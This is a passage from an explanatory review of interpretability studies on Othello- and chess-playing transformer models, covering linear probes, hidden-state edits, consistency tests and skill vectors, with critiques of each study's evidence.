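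Baldwin used the pseudo-inverse to replace the whole hidden state with one calculated from the desired contents of all 64 squares. In about 28,000 tests, this worked best after layers 4 and 5, although probe accuracy peaked at layer 6. The replacement discards everything the board probes don't measure, yet in Baldwin's example the model still clearly separated legal from illegal moves. The later layers therefore seem to require little else from the current token's hidden state, though they still received information from the original game through attention.

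Li and colleagues added a penalty to the gradient search to protect the other squares. This didn't clearly help, since the average error was 0.22 without the penalty and between 0.19 and 0.77 with it, depending on its strength.

After any edit, one should run the probes for the other features at the same layer. Changes there are side effects of the edit, while changes in later layers may be proper consequences of it. For instance, when Baldwin reversed the direction for whose turn it was, the board representation didn't change immediately, but later layers recomputed it for the other player.

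In another experiment, Baldwin trained a model on games in which each player favoured moves near one corner. A probe identified the favoured corner with 99% accuracy, but a similar probe reached 93% on a model trained on ordinary random games, so most of that accuracy was available from the board alone. Editing the model's representation of the favoured corner did immediately disturb the board representation, and it never fully reversed the model's preference.

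### What a successful edit leaves unproved

Most of these edits test only the next move, and a model can do well on that without tracking the board consistently. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests for consistency with pairs of openings that lead to the same board. A model that tracks the board should allow the same continuations after both openings.

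Vafa and colleagues compared the Othello-GPT discussed so far, which learned from random games, with a version that Li and colleagues had trained on championship games. The championship model's top prediction is legal about 95% of the time. For each pair of openings, Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations after one opening and checked whether every move also had a probability above 1% after the other. The model trained on random games passed 98% of the time, and the championship model essentially never did.

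This test is strict because a single legal move with a probability below 1% counts as a failure, and a model of expert play should give some legal moves very low probabilities. A second experiment gives stronger evidence. Vafa and colleagues had the models play whole games but replaced 10% of their moves with random legal ones. The model trained on random games still finished 97% of games without an illegal move, compared with 5% for the championship model. Successful edits on one model therefore don't guarantee that another model with the same architecture represents the board equally well.

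Vafa and colleagues also trained models on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. For one model, trained on random routes, nearly all predicted next turns were legal, and a linear probe could identify the current intersection 99% of the time. When two routes reached the same intersection with the same destination, the model always allowed the same next turn after both, but it allowed the same longer continuations only half the time. A model could have the same weakness even if it predicts the next move correctly after an edit, so a stronger test would maintain the edited board for several moves and check each prediction.

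Edits can't establish the exact form of a representation. Lee and colleagues' two kinds of vector both produced almost no errors, so their edits don't show whether the terms for the squares share parts. They also don't show that the model relies only on the edited term, since a strong edit may override other information the model normally uses. When an edit fails, the model may still use the feature, because the researcher may have chosen the wrong layer or strength, or later layers may have reversed the change.

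## The procedure applied to chess models

In chess, a square has 13 possible contents instead of three, because it can be empty or hold one of six kinds of piece in either colour. That gives 832 combinations of square and content. Telling 13 contents apart takes 12 vectors per square, or 768 in all, so the terms for different squares have to overlap in a hidden state with 512 entries. Castling and en passant (a special pawn capture) also depend on earlier moves, so a sum with one term per square leaves out information needed to determine the legal moves.

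Most chess models learn from games between real players, who repeat the same openings. A model can predict many of these positions from memory without tracking each move. To check for this, *Chess-World-Model* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) trained networks on 10 million human games to output the full state of the game after every move, then tested them on random legal games. Accuracy on human games had largely levelled off at about 18 million parameters. On random games of the same length, network designs still performed differently at about 43 million parameters. A model can therefore score well on human games without tracking the board fully.

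Human games also reflect a hidden variable, the skill of the players. Skill influences which positions arise, so it is correlated with the board.

### Board probes on human games

The Othello model trained on championship games did badly on consistency tests, and attempts to edit its board representation had also gone poorly. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) suspected that the model's 132,921 training games were too few. He trained two chess models on 16 million games from the website Lichess. One has 8 layers and 25 million parameters, the other has 16 layers and 50 million parameters, and both have a width of 512. The models read each game as text, one character at a time, and are trained only to predict the next character. A move such as "Nf3" gives the piece (a knight) and its destination but not the square it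 left, so the model has to infer the starting square.

The larger model's moves were legal 99.8% of the time. It won 64% of its games, counting draws as half, against the weakest setting of the chess engine Stockfish, which plays at about 1300 on the Elo rating scale. The average Elo rating in the training data was 1690. Memorised games can't explain these results, because all 100 games in a random sample had departed from the training data by the tenth turn.

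Karvonen trained linear probes on 10,000 new games and tested them on 10,000 others. The table gives accuracy at the best layer.

| Model | Contents of squares | Player's skill |
|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | 99.1% | 88.6% |
| 16 layers | 99.6% | 90.5% |
| 8 layers, untrained | 75.0% | 70.2% |
| 16 layers, untrained | 74.7% | 69.3% |

At least half the squares are always empty, so high overall accuracy could hide mistakes on the pieces. The F1 score for every kind of piece was at least 0.97 in the trained models, compared with 0.47 to 0.68 in the untrained ones. A baseline that predicts each square's contents from only the move number and the square would be a useful addition, because many pieces stay on their starting squares for much of the game.

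Karvonen used the labels "mine" and "yours" but fitted separate probes for white's moves and black's moves, so the results don't show which encoding the model uses. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) used absolute colours on other chess models. Its probes reached up to 97% accuracy overall and 93% on pieces, even when trained after the model. Absolute colour is therefore much easier to read in chess than in Othello. One likely reason is that chess pieces never change colour, and white and black pawns move in opposite directions.

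### Deleting a piece from the hidden state

To test whether the model uses the board representation, Karvonen found the piece the model was about to move and subtracted that piece's probe direction from h. He then sampled five moves in each of 5,000 positions. The edit raised the share of the larger model's moves that were legal on a board without that piece from 40.5% to 92.0%.

An edit could improve this score by discouraging one move. Moves that become legal only after the deletion, such as a queen moving to the deleted pawn's square, are better evidence. Of the edited model's moves, 85.4% were legal on the original board, so at least 6.6% were legal only on the new board. Before the edit, 0.1% of moves were illegal on the original board.

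These edits used the same strength in every position. When Karvonen instead searched for a strength that worked in each position, the success rate rose to about 98%, which gives a rough idea of how much case-by-case tuning can inflate a result. The edits also had side effects. In one example, deleting a pawn made the other pawns harder for the probes to read.

In the smaller model, editing a single layer worked best at layer 5, where 85.5% of moves were legal. Editing the last layer gave 42.5% legal moves, barely above the 41.0% without an edit.

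Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board states they decoded with probes have no causal role in most of their 24 models. Part of their evidence is that the gradient of the probe's loss was nearly perpendicular to the gradient of the model's prediction loss. But they took both gradients at the last layer, where Karvonen's edit also had almost no effect, so the board state could still have influenced the prediction in earlier layers.

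They built an opponent that chooses legal moves likely to provoke an error. Against a model trained on 16 million human games, it forced an illegal move or a wrongly predicted end of the game in about 38% of games that began with familiar openings and 86% of games that began with 60 random moves. So a model can play almost perfectly legal chess in ordinary games and still track unusual ones badly.

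### What the skill probe may be reading

Karvonen first trained a probe to predict white's rating from hidden states between turns 25 and 35. Its average error was 150 Elo points, compared with 215 for a probe on an untrained network. Most ratings were between 1550 and 1900, which made them hard to tell apart and kept the baseline's error low. He therefore switched to classifying players as below 1550 or above 2050, which gave the accuracies in the table above.

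The skill vector is the average hidden state in 2,000 high-rated games minus the average in 2,000 low-rated ones. Adding it to the hidden state h should make the model play better, and subtracting it should make the model play worse. The table gives win rates against Stockfish over 5,000 games per setting.

| Model and starting position | No edit | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
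| 8 layers, standard | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, standard | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, after 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |
| 16 layers, after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The improvements are stronger evidence than the declines, since many kinds of damage would make a model play worse, though Karvonen checked that over 98% of moves stayed legal. The difference of means also worked better than the probe's own direction, which raised the smaller model's win rate after random moves to only 24.7%. This fits the argument that a difference of means is usually closer to the writing direction.

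But the vector may represent more than skill. The skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 games with random openings as low-skill. Karvonen's explanation is that random moves resemble those of weak players, so the model predicts more weak moves, and the skill vector reverses this. The probe could also be detecting unusual positions, which would explain why the vector helps much more after random moves than in standard games. Random moves are both weak and unusual, so this test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

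Other clues could include the choice of opening, the number of pieces left and recent blunders. A baseline computed from these clues alone would show how much the probe adds. Another useful test would compare strong and weak players who reached the same position, or use games in which strong players took over after a random opening.

### Different routes to the same position

Different move orders often lead to the same chess position, as with 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 and 1. Nf3 Nc6 2. e4 e5. If h were only a sum of terms for the squares, it would be identical after both sequences.

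Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, tested this on a 12-layer model with a width of 768, trained on 94 million Lichess games. Its input gives the start and end square of each move but doesn't name the piece. They collected positions reached by at least ten different move sequences. For each layer, they measured the average cosine similarity between hidden states for the same position and subtracted the average for hidden states in general.

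The difference was 0.04 at the embedding, 0.44 after layer 5 and 0.70 after the last layer. At every layer, it was larger than in any of the 1,000 random regroupings of the hidden states. Davis and colleagues conclude that the hidden states are path independent, meaning they depend on the position and not on how the game reached it.

The evidence supports the weaker claim that h depends strongly on the position or on something closely related to it. Two routes to the same position usually contain many of the same moves and have similar lengths, so their hidden states could be similar even if they only recorded the moves. A better comparison would use games that have the same length and last move but lead to slightly different boards. Even perfect path independence wouldn't show that the terms add, because h could depend only on the board and still contain interactions between squares.

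Davis and colleagues also report that the weights of a probe for piece type and colour together are approximately the sum of the weights of separate probes for each. This doesn't rule out an interaction either. The earlier example h = (A, B, 2AB) contains an interaction, yet adding the probes for A and B still gives a perfect classifier for all four combinations.

### Scoring edits by legal probability

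Davis and colleagues evaluate edits by measuring the total probability that the model gives to legal continuations. Suppose a model gives 60% to a bishop move, 30% to a knight move and 10% to a pawn move. If we delete the bishop from the board but leave the model unedited, the total probability of legal moves falls from 100% to 40%.

Their model gave legal moves an average total probability of 99.7% on the original board and 41.0% on a board without the piece it preferred to move. Subtracting the linear probe's direction for that piece raised the 41.0% to 88.8%, about 81% of the possible improvement. Subtracting the probe direction left the model's top choice unchanged in only 0.05% of cases, while a random vector of the same length left it unchanged in 98.75%, so the effect depends on the direction of the edit and not just its size.

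Edits based on sparse autoencoders reached only about 41%. A model with no edit also scores 41%, so these edits had almost no useful effect. Both this figure and the 88% are average probabilities, although Davis and colleagues describe them as success rates.

They blame the autoencoder's training, which doesn't encourage latents to match chess concepts. For one of the two kinds of edit, averaging may also be at fault. That edit used the difference between the latents' average strengths with and without a given piece on a square, which decodes to a difference of class means for the rebuilt hidden states. But a bishop on c1, its starting square, is much more common early in the game, so the direction also includes other features of early positions. Making the same edit with class means of the original h would show whether the autoencoder or the averaging is at fault.

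The autoencoders lost some readable information. Probes on their latents were at most 88% accurate, while probes on h reached 95%. Even a probe on the embedding, which contains only the latest token and its place in the sequence, reached 78%.

After 1. e4 d5, the model gave a 76% probability to capturing the pawn on d5. Davis and colleagues then edited several terms at once, changing four squares so that black's pawns would be where they are after 1. e4 e5, which blocks white's e-pawn. The model now gave 76% to moving the pawn on d2 and almost nothing to moving the blocked pawn. We would expect this if the terms add, but it is a single case.

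### Changing only the skill setting

*Playing Dumb* avoids the correlation between skill and position by using Maia-2, a model that predicts human moves from the current board and the players' ratings. Because the ratings are a separate input, *Playing Dumb* can keep the board and the model's weights fixed and vary only the skill setting, from below 1100 to at least 2000 in 11 steps. Every position occurs once at every setting, so skill and position are balanced. Any change in the hidden state for a given position must therefore come from the skill setting.

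The researchers trained probes for 172 concepts that a program can label from the board, such as a knight attacking two valuable pieces. On equal numbers of positive and negative examples, the probes averaged 96% accuracy. For a typical concept, accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.57 percentage points across the 11 settings. Probes trained at one setting were about 95.5% accurate at the others, and about 93% accurate when moved from the highest setting to the lowest. Maia-2's weaker moves at low settings therefore don't come from losing this information.

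Maia-2's design makes this result less surprising. The board enters the residual stream before the skill setting has any effect, and the setting then changes only the attention queries in two transformer blocks. These queries help determine how much information moves between tokens. Any concept that a probe can already read before the two blocks will probably stay readable at every setting. Probing the input to the first block would show how much of the 96% this explains.

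Successful transfer between skill settings doesn't rule out an interaction between skill and board concepts. A stricter test on the same data would be to subtract h at the lowest setting from h at the highest for each position and check whether the difference is the same vector every time. It may well vary between positions, since skill acts by changing attention.

The researchers tested whether better moves could be decoded from Maia-2's hidden states at low skill settings. They chose positions where the model blunders at low settings but finds the best move at high ones, then retrained only the output layer, separately for each of 71 concepts. In the lowest skill band, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 82.8%. Training only on hidden states from the highest setting still raised it to 80.0%.

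The retrained output layer is a linear probe for the best move, so this is evidence that the best move can be recovered from the model's representations, but not that the model uses that information. Each layer was trained only on positions where the best move responds to one concept, for instance by capturing a poorly defended piece on a particular square. It may have learned to do well on these positions through a shortcut, such as favouring captures on that square. That would also explain why, in all but the lowest skill band, these layers did worse than the original on positions chosen for other concepts.

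A second experiment kept the original output layer and amplified autoencoder latents associated with the concept. The share of best moves rose to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for random latents. This is better evidence that the concepts can influence Maia-2's choice of move. But the edit was in the last block, so some latents may have raised the scores of particular moves directly.

### Human concepts and Chess960

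Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, probed a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. The model takes the current board as input instead of a list of moves. The researchers tested six strategic concepts, such as control of the centre, using positions that experts had chosen to illustrate them.

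The best probes were about 80% to 85% accurate at layers 2 and 5, but accuracy typically fell to between 50% and 65% by layer 15 of 18. Lomasov and colleagues interpret this as a drift from human concepts to "alien" ones. A simpler explanation is that the late layers mainly prepare the output, as in Othello-GPT, which no longer requires the concepts to be linearly readable.

They then tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start, so memorised openings are of little use. Their new dataset has 40 positions for each concept. These are the results for their most accurate method, which looks for a direction with few nonzero entries:

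| Concept | Trained and tested on standard chess | Trained on standard, tested on Chess960 | Trained and tested on Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing a-, b- and c-pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% | 74.2% |
| Advancing f-, g- and h-pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% | 68.7% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% | 74.6% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% | 72.5% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% | 65.6% |
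| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% | 76.5% |

Lomasov and colleagues describe the drop from the first column to the second as 10% to 20%. Across their three probing methods, it ranged from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points and averaged 7.6.

They conclude that the model relies on memorised patterns instead of understanding the concepts. But the probes, rather than the model, may depend on standard positions, as the probes for horses in photographs depended on the background. Training new probes on Chess960 could settle this, but 240 positions are very few for hidden states with 1,024 entries. The most flexible probe, which sees every token, was only 52% to 70% accurate. It could in principle copy the logistic regression, which did better, so the shortage of data or the training method must be limiting some of these scores.

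The study includes no baseline from an untrained network or the raw board, and no edits. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* includes all three kinds of check in the same model for one concept, the absolute pin, where a piece can't legally move because that would expose its king to attack. A linear probe clearly beat baselines that used the raw board, an untrained model or random labels.

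Shifting h along the pin direction changed the model's evaluation of positions but rarely its recommended move. An equally strong shift along the direction for a broader feature, a king in line with a bishop, rook or queen, had a larger effect, although the two directions were nearly perpendicular. The change in evaluation is therefore weak evidence that the model uses a term specifically for pins.

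### Which questions the studies answered

Neither Karvonen nor Davis and colleagues measured how much of the board representation consists of interactions between squares, and *Playing Dumb* didn't measure the interaction between board and skill. Additivity is therefore the least tested of the four questions.

| Study | Recoverability | Baseline | Additivity | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen | Yes, for board and skill | Untrained network | No direct test | Yes for the board; the skill vector affects play but may not be only skill |
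| Davis and colleagues | Yes, for the board | Embedding; no edit and random edits | Indirect evidence only | Yes, with linear probe directions |
| *Playing Dumb* | Yes, for 172 concepts | Random latents for edits, none for probes | Probes transfer between skill settings | Partial evidence from amplified latents |
| Lomasov and colleagues | Partly; lower in late layers and on Chess960 | None | No test | No test |
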